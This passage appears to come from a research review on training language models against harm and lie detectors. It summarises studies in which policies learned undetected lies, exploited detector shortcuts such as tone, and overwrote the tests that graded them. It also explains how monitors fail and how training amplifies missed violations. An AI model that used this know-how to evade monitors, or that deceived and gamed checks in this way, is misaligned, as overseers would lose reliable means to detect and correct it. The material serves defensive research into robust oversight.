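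The researchers inserted short phrases of this kind into harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. A detector trained on that dataset caught 67.4% of the harmful test responses before the change. Inserting a single phrase made it miss more than half of those, or 37.7% of all harmful test responses. Three control phrases together had this effect on only 0.7% of all harmful test responses. Two detectors trained on data with more varied harmless answers missed about 5%, close to their rate with control phrases. This is good evidence for the shortcut explanation, although the detectors also differed in other ways.

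Feng and colleagues then suppressed a few internal components in seven detectors. The average share of responses hidden by the phrases fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

Changing the whole style of a response can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote responses in other styles while keeping their meaning. One style raised the miss rates of three harm detectors by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points but made a fourth stricter. Another style slightly improved all four. Human judgements hardly changed. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested language models that judged the safety of answers, and a superficial feature of tone swayed most of them. The judges that agreed best with people were not necessarily the hardest to sway, so agreement with human labels is a poor guide to robustness.

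Standard validation often can't reveal a shortcut because the test data contain it too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect in classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations. Their AUC, the probability of scoring a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same 18 datasets. It fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training, which means the classifiers misranked 22 times as many pairs of malicious and harmless prompts.

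Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could infer the label by recognizing the source dataset. Another classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. Fomin estimates that between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind. Reweighting the examples and several other standard remedies didn't close the gap.

### Shortcuts in lie detectors

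Lie detectors that read activations have a further difficulty, because truth tends to correlate with other things a model represents. A true answer is usually also more likely and more consistent with instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test sets that reverse these correlations and ran eight earlier detectors on them. Every detector failed at least one test.

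The detector trained on Cundy and Gleave's data was fairly good at recognizing falsehoods told in character, such as those of a model playing a flat-earther, with an AUC of 0.90. But when the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it, the AUC was 0.03, which means the detector almost always rated the true answer as more deceptive. Its training data contained nearly 130,000 responses, so a lack of examples probably wasn't the cause.

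Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new detector on data in which true answers often disobeyed instructions. It passed all three tests it was designed to pass. It also scored 0.98 on the falsehoods told in character, which were not in its training data. They don't consider the problem solved. On another model, an earlier detector passed the same three tests but scored only 0.17 when true and false answers both followed a prompt to play a character, so it probably relied on an unidentified shortcut.

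*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that changes in writing style reduced a detector's AUC from above 0.99 to an average of 0.49 on a 27-billion-parameter model. Training on four styles raised the AUC to 0.98 on four others, but this second experiment also used activations from a different layer of the model. At that layer, a detector without the extra training already scored 0.92 on those other four styles, so the varied data helped less than the rise from 0.49 to 0.98 suggests.

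Kumar also found that the detector gave equally high scores when a model was instructed to lie but answered truthfully. It may have learned to recognize the instruction instead of the lie. The same kind of shortcut can cause false alarms. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, shows that deception detectors often flag sarcasm and actors' lines that a model was asked to repeat.

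A detector that has learned to recognize instructed lies could miss lies told without instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on their own detectors, which had an AUC of 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The detectors separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but flagged only 9% and 2% of the spontaneous lies, respectively. A high overall AUC can easily hide this failure. If 4% of the lies were spontaneous, a detector that was perfect on instructed lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones would still have an AUC of 0.98.

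Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies are subtle. People might disagree about whether some of them are lies at all. The image experiments avoid this problem, since everyone agrees that a slightly altered image of a dog still shows a dog. But if reviewers split evenly on 10% of a policy's outputs, no detector could agree with a randomly chosen reviewer more than 95% of the time. A policy could move toward these disputed outputs without exploiting any flaw in the detector's features.

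### What carries over from images to a policy

The distinction between how likely errors are and how far away they are also applies to policies, where distance is the KL divergence needed to make missed violations common. This distance also grows slowly as errors become rarer. The claim that every input is within an imperceptible change of an error doesn't carry over to text. The concentration theorems don't establish a similar claim for text, because nobody has shown that fluent answers are spread out in the way the theorems require.

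The half-space formula applies more directly to detectors that read activations, because many of them are linear and so have a flat boundary. The activations in Kumar's largest model have 5,376 dimensions. If random noise in them made a linear detector miss a particular lie 1% of the time, a shift of 2.33 standard deviations in the right direction would reach the boundary, while the noise itself would typically be about 73 standard deviations long. Training can shift activations by changing the model's weights, but not necessarily in the direction needed while the model still tells the same lie. The formula therefore gives the size of the shift required but doesn't show whether a policy could learn it.

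Evidence from language best supports the account based on predictive but fragile features. Detectors fail, as the account predicts, on violations that share features with the harmless examples in their training data, and changing the data reduces these failures. The features in text are often obvious to a reader, whereas those in images can be invisible. This may help developers who look for them, but it may also make the features easier for a policy to use. The image searches could follow the classifier's gradients to any kind of error, but a policy can learn only from errors it samples. It is therefore more likely to exploit a shortcut such as a common tone or format, which probably already appears in many of its samples, than an isolated bug.

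## Does training create missed violations or amplify existing ones?

Training against a detector might leave missed violations as common, relative to safe outputs, as they were in the reference policy. It might instead make them more common, or lead to kinds that the reference policy almost never produced. A developer can find violations that the reference policy already produces by sampling from it before training, but that check is much less useful if training changes the frequency or kinds of missed violations.

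### The mixture that ideal training preserves

The ideal solution under a KL penalty of weight β weights each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β), so for any two outputs to the same prompt

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

If two outputs earn the same reward, training doesn't change their relative odds. Training against a detector that gives every passed output a reward of 1 therefore leaves the mixture of passed outputs unchanged, however small β is. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) compares such training to a filter because it changes how often outputs pass but not the mixture of those that do.

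Suppose that 90% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are safe, 9% are violations that the detector catches, and 1% are violations that it misses. Even if training removed every caught violation, missed violations would make up only 1 in 91 of the remaining answers, or about 1.1%, and the total violation rate would fall from 10% to 1.1%.

Now suppose the reward is 1 for a safe answer, 2 for a missed violation and −1 for a caught violation. Cundy and Gleave used these values for truthful answers, undetected lies and detected lies. The odds of a missed violation against a safe answer start at 1 to 90, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β).

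| β | Missed violations if all passed answers earn 1 | Missed violations if they earn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| 0.25 | 1.1% | 37.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 99.6% |

Weakening the KL penalty doesn't change the mixture of passed answers if they all earn the same reward, but if violations earn more than the other passed answers, it increases their share. The effect depends on the extra reward divided by β, so an extra reward of 0.1 at β = 0.1 changes the odds of a violation as much as an extra reward of 1 at β = 1.

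The extra reward for missed violations can come from the task or from the detector's own score. Suppose the reward is one minus the detector's probability of harm, and the detector assigns a probability of 0.05 to a typical safe answer but only 0.01 to the violations it misses. This small difference multiplies the odds of those violations by 1.5 at β = 0.1 and by 55 at β = 0.01.

Training can also greatly increase harm without changing the mix of answers that pass the detector. If 90% of the answers to a dangerous prompt are caught violations, 5% are safe and 5% are missed violations, removing every caught violation raises the share of missed violations from 5% to 50%. They were rare at first only because the policy mostly produced violations the detector caught.

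For the same reason, totals over many prompts can mislead. Suppose 90% of the answers to one prompt pass and all of those are safe, while 10% of the answers to another pass and half of those are missed violations. Over both prompts, 5% of passed answers are missed violations. Once every answer passes, this share rises to 25%, although the share for each prompt has not changed. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect alone would raise the pooled share of errors by 5.7 percentage points in their experiments, so they measure the share for each prompt and average the results.

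### Why real training departs from the ideal

Real training takes a limited number of small steps, often with a weak KL penalty or none, so it may end far from the ideal solution. The ideal solution multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded outputs by the same factor, even if one is much rarer, but a gradient step raises the common one's probability more because the policy samples it more often.

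Li and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which the policy has a separate adjustable number for every output and a pass earns 1. For one safe and one missed output,

rate of change of ln(missed/safe) = (missed share − safe share) × (1 − pass rate)

up to a constant. Treating each group in the first example as a single output gives (0.01 − 0.90) × 0.09 = −0.08, so the missed violation loses ground to the safe answer. On a prompt where the missed violation was already the more common of the two, it would gain.

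If violations earn extra reward, the outcome can reverse during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to describe how a behaviour spreads under GRPO:

change in a behaviour's log-weight per batch = constant × its share of outputs × its mean advantage

Suppose safe answers get a reward of 1, missed violations 2 and caught violations −1. With very large groups, their mean advantages are 0.29, 2.0 and −3.1, respectively. A missed violation has about seven times the advantage of a safe answer, but safe answers are 90 times as common, so the first update raises their log-weight about 13 times as much as that of missed violations. Later, when hardly any caught violations remain, the average reward is slightly above 1. Safe answers then have a small negative advantage, and missed violations become more common at their expense. A developer who stopped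 a trial run early could see missed violations declining relative to safe answers and wrongly conclude that the reward was harmless.

The same report finds that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically during training. Predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward. The report compares predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs.

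### What other prompts contribute

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding an answer to one question can make a similar answer more likely for other questions, including questions where the detector would flag it. Li and colleagues built an experiment to isolate this effect.

The researchers trained a small transformer, with 101,706 parameters, to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9. There were only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, the two-digit strings, so they could compute the exact probability of every answer at every step. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each prompt. Its error rate stayed the same, but the number of prompts that shared the same wrong answer varied from 1 to 64. The model first learned from data in which 3% of the weight went to these wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning began, it answered correctly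 44.1% of the time, and 12.8% of its rewarded answers were wrong.

The checker's error rate was the same whether it accepted each wrong answer on only one prompt or accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, but training led to different results. After 400 steps, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong had fallen to 0.025 in the first case and was 0.160 in the second. Accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%, respectively.

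The cause is a push from each prompt to all the others. Let V be the pass rate, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same on every prompt. Where the checker accepts the wrong answer, that answer earns 1 and so beats the average reward by 1 − V. Where the checker rejects it, it falls short of the average by V. If a fraction u of the model's total probability for this answer lies on prompts that accept it, the average push is

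u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

Training pushes up the frequency of an error that is accepted almost everywhere the model makes it, and pushes down the frequency of one that is rejected on most prompts. The pass rate rises during training, so the same error can spread early and decline later. With u = 0.7, the push is +0.2 at a pass rate of 50% and −0.2 at 90%.

Li and colleagues' full version also weights each prompt by how strongly an update on it affects the other prompts. They stress that it describes only one of several influences of similar size, so it suggests which way errors will move but can't predict their final level. A separate experiment varied the error rate and the number of prompts sharing an error. The number of prompts explained 43% of the variation in how far the odds of a rewarded error shifted, and the error rate explained 12%.

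The fraction u depends on the model as well as the checker. In the main experiment, early training had taught the model to make each error mostly on the prompts where the checker would later accept it. When the checker accepted an error on 16 of the 64 prompts, those 16 held 68% of the model's probability for that error. Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a model that gave one wrong answer about equally often on every prompt, and changed only which prompts the checker accepted it on. Training suppressed the answer in all six settings where the checker still rejected it on some prompts, from 32 prompts to 63.

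To confirm that the shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, with the same starting weights. With separate copies, the number of prompts accepting an error no longer had a clear effect. Even when all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by 0.090, and accuracy reached 95.9%.

The learning rate determined whether errors rose above their initial level. The main results used the smallest learning rate that brought the checker's reward close to its maximum, since a developer without access to the ground truth might choose it that way. The table compares this setting with two others.

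| Training method | Change in the share of errors, accepted on one prompt | Change, accepted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, a common update rule, at the selected learning rate | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam at three times that learning rate | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with groups of 8 | −0.103 | +0.663 |

The increase of 0.028 in the first row is smaller than its standard error of 0.050. One of the ten runs ended at 0.56, while the median was 0.11, slightly below the starting level. That setting is therefore no evidence that training amplifies errors, but the other two are. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs. At the two highest learning rates tried with Adam, even errors accepted on a single prompt became more common, and accuracy collapsed. But at every learning rate at which training converged, errors ended up more common when more prompts shared them.

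A KL penalty moved the results back toward the original mixture, which sometimes made them worse. For errors accepted on one prompt, a penalty of weight 0.3 stopped their share from falling, and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the policy close to its original mixture even when training would have reached a better one.

The formula is fairly reassuring about narrow blind spots in safety detectors. If 91% of outputs pass at the start, training makes a kind of violation more likely only if more than 91% of the policy's probability for it lies on prompts where the detector misses it. A shortcut based on tone could meet that condition, because the same tone may work on almost any prompt, but a gap in the detector's knowledge of one chemical probably couldn't. Shared weights could also help safe answers spread, because refusals are much alike across prompts, whereas correct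 products have little in common.

Li and colleagues had to teach their model the errors. In their setting, a shared error means an identical two-digit answer, whereas violations in ordinary language would share a manner or a strategy. No one has yet measured u for a large language model and a real checker.

### A condition for growth

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a more general condition that determines whether the share of errors among passed outputs is growing at a given moment. The condition applies to any policy trained by very small gradient steps against a fixed checker.

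Divide outputs into three groups: G for safe outputs, H for missed violations and N for flagged outputs. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the group more likely fastest. Let q be the share of missed violations among passed outputs. This share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

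Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the change that favours safe outputs over flagged ones also favours missed violations over safe outputs. When it is negative, learning to be safe makes missed violations less likely relative to safe outputs.

They call the second term hack bias. It arises because missed violations contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of passed outputs. It can't be negative, and if the directions stay the same, it grows as missed violations spread, which creates a feedback loop.

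In the simplest case, where the policy has one output per group and a separate number for each, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. Missed violations then increase relative to safe outputs only if they already make up more than half of what passes. When they make up 1 in 91, the sum is −0.98, which matches Li and colleagues' formula for a single prompt.

The result changes if the policy can't adjust the groups separately. Suppose training can change only how reassuring the policy's tone is. Caught violations have 0 units of this tone, safe outputs have 1 and missed violations have 2. The first term is then (2 − 1) × (1 − 0) = 1, so missed violations become more likely from the start, however rare they are. Each unit of tone multiplies an output's probability by some factor, and the table shows what happens as training increases that factor.

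| Factor per unit of tone | Caught violations | Safe outputs | Missed violations | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 9.0% | 90.0% | 1.0% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 93.8% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 89.2% | 9.9% | 99.1% |
| 90 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 99.9% |

Every passed output earns the same reward here, and ideal training would keep missed violations at 1.1%. Missed violations spread only because they have more of the property that separates safe outputs from caught violations. The pass rate rises throughout, but the share of safe outputs rises and then falls. Training would slow sharply as the detector had fewer outputs left to flag, so a run might end long before the last row. A large language model can change far more than its tone, but small training steps may still change tone first if that is the easiest way to earn reward.

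Moya and colleagues give a second condition for the moment when reward rises while correctness falls. With p for the pass rate, it is

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The left side is the loss of safe outputs as violations make up a larger share of what passes, and the right side is the gain from more outputs passing. In the table, the two are equal at a factor of 3, where safe outputs peak. In a test with a language model, the reward from the checker rose while correctness fell, until the researchers began auditing some of the accepted answers.

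Both conditions assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer, but safety detectors raise false alarms. The growth condition still works if G includes only the safe outputs that pass, because the reward depends only on what the detector passes. But the second condition would then leave out the safe outputs that the detector flags, so it couldn't show whether safe outputs overall were becoming more or less common.

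### Behaviour that spreads without a detector error

A bad behaviour can grow even if the checker makes no mistakes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training changes traits that the reward doesn't target. A trait can be any measurable property of an output, such as flattery. For a trait that depends only on the text,

change in the trait's average level = covariance of (new probability / old probability) with the trait

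This is the selection part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. The trait becomes more common if outputs that have it gain more probability than other outputs, for whatever reason. For missed violations, this is the reweighting identity from the section on distribution shift with the old rate subtracted.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a 500-million-parameter language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied across runs, from 10% to 90%. After 100 updates, the researchers measured how readily the model followed wrong suggestions on 512 test questions.

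Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time learned to follow almost every wrong one. The checker rejected every wrong answer, so training never rewarded this. It did reward them for agreeing with correct suggestions, and this carried over to wrong ones. A policy could likewise learn a kind of violation from safe outputs that share the violation's style or strategy, even if its training samples contain no missed violations.

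The equation closely matched the measured changes, but calculating it requires the probabilities from both before and after an update, so it can't by itself predict the next change.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, address the same problem for misaligned traits. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can remove the cause instead of suppressing the symptom. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggested the same. Li and colleagues' result is a small-scale parallel, since errors shared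 by many prompts gained from being rewarded in many places.

### Inheritance against amplification

Researchers who study flawed answer checkers disagree about where a trained model's rewarded errors come from. Some conclude that the model inherits them from its reference policy in roughly the original proportions, and others that reinforcement learning actively amplifies them. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "amplify", but its claim that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining is about where behaviours originate, and is compatible with either view.

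The main theoretical argument for inheritance is that the mixture stays unchanged at the ideal solution. Experiments with random errors also support inheritance, since those errors mostly slow learning without changing its direction. Li and colleagues cite *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* as further evidence because its results suggest that the starting model already wrote the kinds of wrong programs that the trained models were rewarded for.

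The case for amplification rests on experiments in which one strategy came to dominate, as with the planted keyword in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Gupta and Joshi summarize several others:

- Helff and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles with a checker that tested only the final labels. From about step 250, the checker's reward and the true reward drifted apart, and one trained model avoided finding the underlying rule on up to 74% of hard tasks.
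- Khalifa and colleagues let models overwrite the tests that graded them. Cheating took hold in 2 of 6 cases where earlier training had included some examples of it, and in 2 of 8 cases with reinforcement learning alone. At its peak, it made up 80% to 90% of outputs.
- Wu and colleagues gave models similar access to the program that evaluated them. The first attempts to cheat failed and became rarer, but later ones succeeded. One model ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

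Chance also matters. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 10 runs on mathematics problems with a yes-or-no judge differed only in their random seeds, yet 5 collapsed onto worthless answers that the judge accepted and 5 didn't. If inheritance alone determined the outcome, all 10 should have ended similarly, so the result probably depended on which errors each policy happened to sample early enough.

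Li and colleagues suggest that the two groups of studies examined different kinds of error. A wrong program that passes three weak tests usually works on only one task, while overwriting the tests works on every task. Based on their experiment, one would expect training to suppress the first kind and amplify the second. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit the evidence perfectly, since the study of weak programming tests found that rewarded errors held steady instead of declining. Some studies also report shares pooled over all prompts, which can rise under pure inheritance.

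Training can only amplify violations in the strict sense, because every text already has some probability under the reference policy, but in practice a strategy is new if no sample of realistic size from that policy would have contained it. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into new strategies. They studied reasoning in an artificial environment where they knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. If the same holds for deception, a policy could assemble a missed violation from parts that are each common and harmless in the reference policy's outputs, and a search of those outputs for complete violations would not find it.

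## When does training against a lie detector produce honesty?

A policy trained against a lie detector could become honest, or it could learn to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave observed both outcomes and varied the training conditions to find out what determines which one occurs. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the study by the research organization FAR.AI, lists three conditions that favour honesty: the detector catches a large share of lies, the policy learns from fixed examples instead of its own outputs, and the KL penalty is strong.

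### How the experiment worked

The study used DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples written by commercial language models. In each example, an AI assistant has some background facts, usually including at least one that is sensitive, and a user asks about them. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Every example includes a truthful and a deceptive answer. Cundy and Gleave call an answer deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

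The detector used 5% of the examples, with 2,925 for training and 325 for setting its threshold. Another 5% served as the final test, and the remaining 58,500 were for training the policy. The detector was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability. Its inputs were the original model's activations halfway through the network, at the end of the answer. For the main model, which had 8 billion parameters, the detector's AUC was 0.993.

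The detector affected only the labels. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for pairwise choices, turned the values of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie into preferences:

probability of preferring the lie = exp(value of lie) / (exp(value of lie) + exp(value of truth))

An undetected lie therefore wins 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for a detected lie, but their formula gives 12%, the figure Hollinsworth and colleagues use for the same values.

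The researchers first produced the reference policy by training the model to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained it further with one of two preference-learning methods. They used GPT-4o to classify the final policy's answers as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

### The share of lies caught

With GRPO, how often the policy deceived depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate. A policy trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies was deceptive in 8% of its answers, compared with 22% for the original model. When the detector caught only 57%, the trained policy was deceptive in 93% of its answers. Deception rose abruptly, exceeding 85% once the true positive rate fell below roughly 75%. Cundy and Gleave also mention turning points of about 70% and 60%, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters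 all had low deception rates when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

Developers usually set the false alarm rate first, which determines the share of lies caught. The table applies the detector's measured rates to the 58,500 training examples.

| False alarm rate | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Lies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 68% | about 60 | about 18,700 |
| 1% | about 91% | about 590 | about 5,300 |
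| over 10% | over 99% | over 5,850 | under 590 |

Lowering a detector's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% can therefore make training produce deceptive policies instead of honest ones. This is easy to do by accident with a small validation set. When Cundy and Gleave allowed no false alarms on about 300 validation examples, the detector caught only 50% to 60% of lies.

The true positive rate also affects how much the policy can learn about the detector's errors. If the detector catches 95% of lies, the reward model that scores a GRPO policy's answers has about 2,900 undetected lies to learn from, compared with about 17,600 if the detector catches 70%.

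Cundy and Gleave also trained a second reward model on the values 2, 1 and −1 instead of the noisier preferences. It recognized about 35% of undetected lies when the detector caught 88% of lies, and about 55% when the detector caught 70%. Policies trained with it needed a more accurate detector to become honest, so a better reward model can make the same detector riskier to use. But they doubt that the reward model's improvement alone explains why deception rose from about 25% to 90% when the detector's catch rate fell from 88% to 70%. GRPO's feedback loop may contribute, since every rewarded lie makes similar lies more common in the next batch.

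### Fixed examples and the policy's own answers

GRPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns from answers the current policy writes. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is *off-policy*. It trains on fixed pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a reward model. With the same labels, DPO policies were deceptive in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic true positive rates, and deception rose gradually as the detector got worse.

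One benchmark is a policy that lies as often as the labellers prefer lies. Labellers prefer the lie 12% of the time when the detector catches it and 73% of the time when the detector misses it, so if the detector catches a share t of lies, the benchmark rate is 0.12t + 0.73(1 − t). With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the DPO policy lied in 15% of its answers, below the benchmark of 23%. With a detector that caught 57%, the GRPO policy lied in 93% of its answers, far above the benchmark of 38%.

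Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. DPO trains on one lie per prompt, paired with one truthful answer. The two answers differ in many ways, so a single preference reveals little about why the detector missed the lie. GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt from the policy and scores each one. The policy can therefore learn what distinguishes the lies that score well and produce more of them, and this process repeats over 150,000 answers.

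The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of exploration, because only GRPO used a reward model. Avoiding exploration also has drawbacks, since on-policy methods generally perform better, and a policy that explores too little to find the detector's errors may miss better honest answers too.

### The KL penalty

A stronger KL penalty partly made up for a weaker detector. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, around 90% of the GRPO policy's answers were undetected lies when the penalty's weight β was below 0.05, but deception fell towards zero as β increased. With a detector that caught about 91%, β made much less difference, probably because the reward model had learned too little about undetected lies to reward them. DPO policies tested at a similar true positive rate were deceptive in fewer than 10% of answers at every β.

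The penalty favours honesty only if the reference policy is honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two predictors of a trained policy's undetected deception: the reference policy's undetected deception and the reward model's preference for undetected lies. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, they found no significant difference between the sizes of the two effects. Cundy and Gleave question whether developers of the largest models would accept a strong penalty, since training for reasoning models has used ever smaller values of the penalty coefficient β.

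### Noise or exploitation?

If the detector's errors were random, a policy couldn't make its lies harder to catch. A lie would then earn on average

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

where t is again the true positive rate. An honest answer earns 1, so lying would pay only if the detector caught less than a third of lies. The preference formula gives a similar limit of 38%.

The same calculation shows why a developer might want the scheme. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on 300 lies catches 80% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. Experts would label 18,000 answers, including those needed to train the detector. If they instead checked 18,000 answers at random, they would catch only 15% of lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55. With the detector, it would be −0.4.

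At a true positive rate of 57%, lies would receive an average reward of 0.29, less than honest answers, so a policy that couldn't exploit the detector's errors should have learned to be honest. The GRPO policy lied in 93% of its answers. To get more reward from lying than from honesty, it had to find lies that the detector missed more than two-thirds of the time. It evidently did, because nearly all of its answers scored below the training threshold. If the detector's errors had been random, it would still have caught about 57% of the lies, so the policy was exploiting those errors. Mistakes in the reward model can't fully explain the result, because the lies also passed the detector itself.

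The policy did not fully exploit the detector. Many of its lies scored just under the training threshold but much higher than honest answers, probably because the labels depended only on whether a lie passed, so there was little to gain from lowering its score further. A developer could still have caught many of these lies by lowering the threshold, but this would have caused more false alarms.

However, high scores alone don't identify a deceptive policy. The DPO policy trained with the detector that caught 82% of lies also had raised scores, although 85% of its answers were truthful. A lower threshold would have flagged many of those truthful answers.

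### Limits of the experiment

The results come from one dataset, in which every comparison paired a truth with a lie. A formula replaced the labellers, and the study didn't measure how useful the answers were. The largest policy had 8 billion parameters, and the starting models had already been through training that encouraged honesty. The detector always read the original model's activations as it processed the text. A policy could therefore change its wording, but not how the original model represented a given answer.

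The judge may also have missed some lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a judge prompt like the original with a stricter version that also counted misleading omissions. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a detector set to catch 70% of lies, the stricter prompt raised the measured deception rate from 57.5% to 74%. A human reviewer who hadn't seen either verdict agreed with the stricter one in 28 of 33 disputed cases. For the original model, the rate rose only from 23.5% to 30%, so the less strict prompt missed more deception in the trained policy.

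### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. High true positive rates again led to mostly honest policies, although deception changed more gradually with the detector's accuracy. They think the most likely reasons for this difference are their tighter control of the KL divergence and shorter training of the reward model.

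With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. Before this training, the smallest models were deceptive in about 80% of answers and the largest in fewer than 20%. The larger models' initial honesty helped to offset the stronger preference that larger reward models showed for undetected lies when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer.

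Both studies also tried a scheme that skips expert review and gives every flagged answer a value of −1. With 60,000 pairs, a true positive rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, it would save 48,600 expert labels. In preliminary tests, Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. They suspected that the reward model learned more about the detector from the false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't see this rise, even when the detector flagged about half of honest answers. Their result is plausible because, with that many false alarms, an honest answer gets an average value of 0, while a lie that the detector catches 99% of the time averages −0.97.

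These true positive rates may overstate how well detectors catch lies that arise in other ways. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that detectors can perform substantially worse on lies that models learned to tell through training than on lies told under instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues' detectors flagged only 9% and 2% of the lies that two models told without being instructed to. At those detection rates, lies would earn an average of 1.73 and 1.94 under Cundy and Gleave's payoffs. Training would then reward lying from the start, without the policy first having to find an exploitable error.

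### Detectors as the training signal

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used a measure of deception directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which substantially reduced deception in conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that this approach assumes developers know the truth for every example, which they often don't. They also cite work in which models trained with reinforcement learning against deception detectors learned to evade them unless the KL penalty or the detector's weight was suitably chosen.

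Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, obtained a more favourable result for factual errors. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims. The reward came from classifiers that read the original model's activations on the policy's text. The complete system, which also detected errors as the model wrote and chose the best of 32 corrections, reduced false claims by 58%. The policy's own improvement accounted for 10 percentage points of this reduction. The policy made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

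Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the policy than evading the classifiers. Their incentives also differed from Cundy and Gleave's, because no labeller favoured a bad correction over a good one when the classifier had accepted the bad one. A factual error also isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may believe the false claim.

It may also matter whether the policy can change the activations that the detector reads. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites evidence that a detector fitted before training stays largely reliable even if its score is used as a reward, provided no gradient passes through it. If a gradient does pass through it, training can directly adjust the model's weights to move its activations across the detector's threshold.

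*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the riskier method of training a model against detectors that read its activations. A model trained against fixed detectors soon satisfied them but still complied with many harmful requests. When the researchers refitted the detectors after every update, using the same labelled examples but the current model's activations, harmful compliance fell.

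They also used refitted detectors to train Qwen3-14B for honesty. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of detector. The answers stayed coherent, and general ability hardly changed. New linear detectors fitted after training still separated honest from dishonest answers with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. The test used only 100 MASK prompts, and the researchers chose the best checkpoints by MASK score, which could somewhat inflate the measured gains. The training gave the model no reward for lying successfully, so it doesn't show whether refitted detectors would keep a policy honest under the incentives that Cundy and Gleave studied.

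## Does harm move into the detector's blind spot during safety training?

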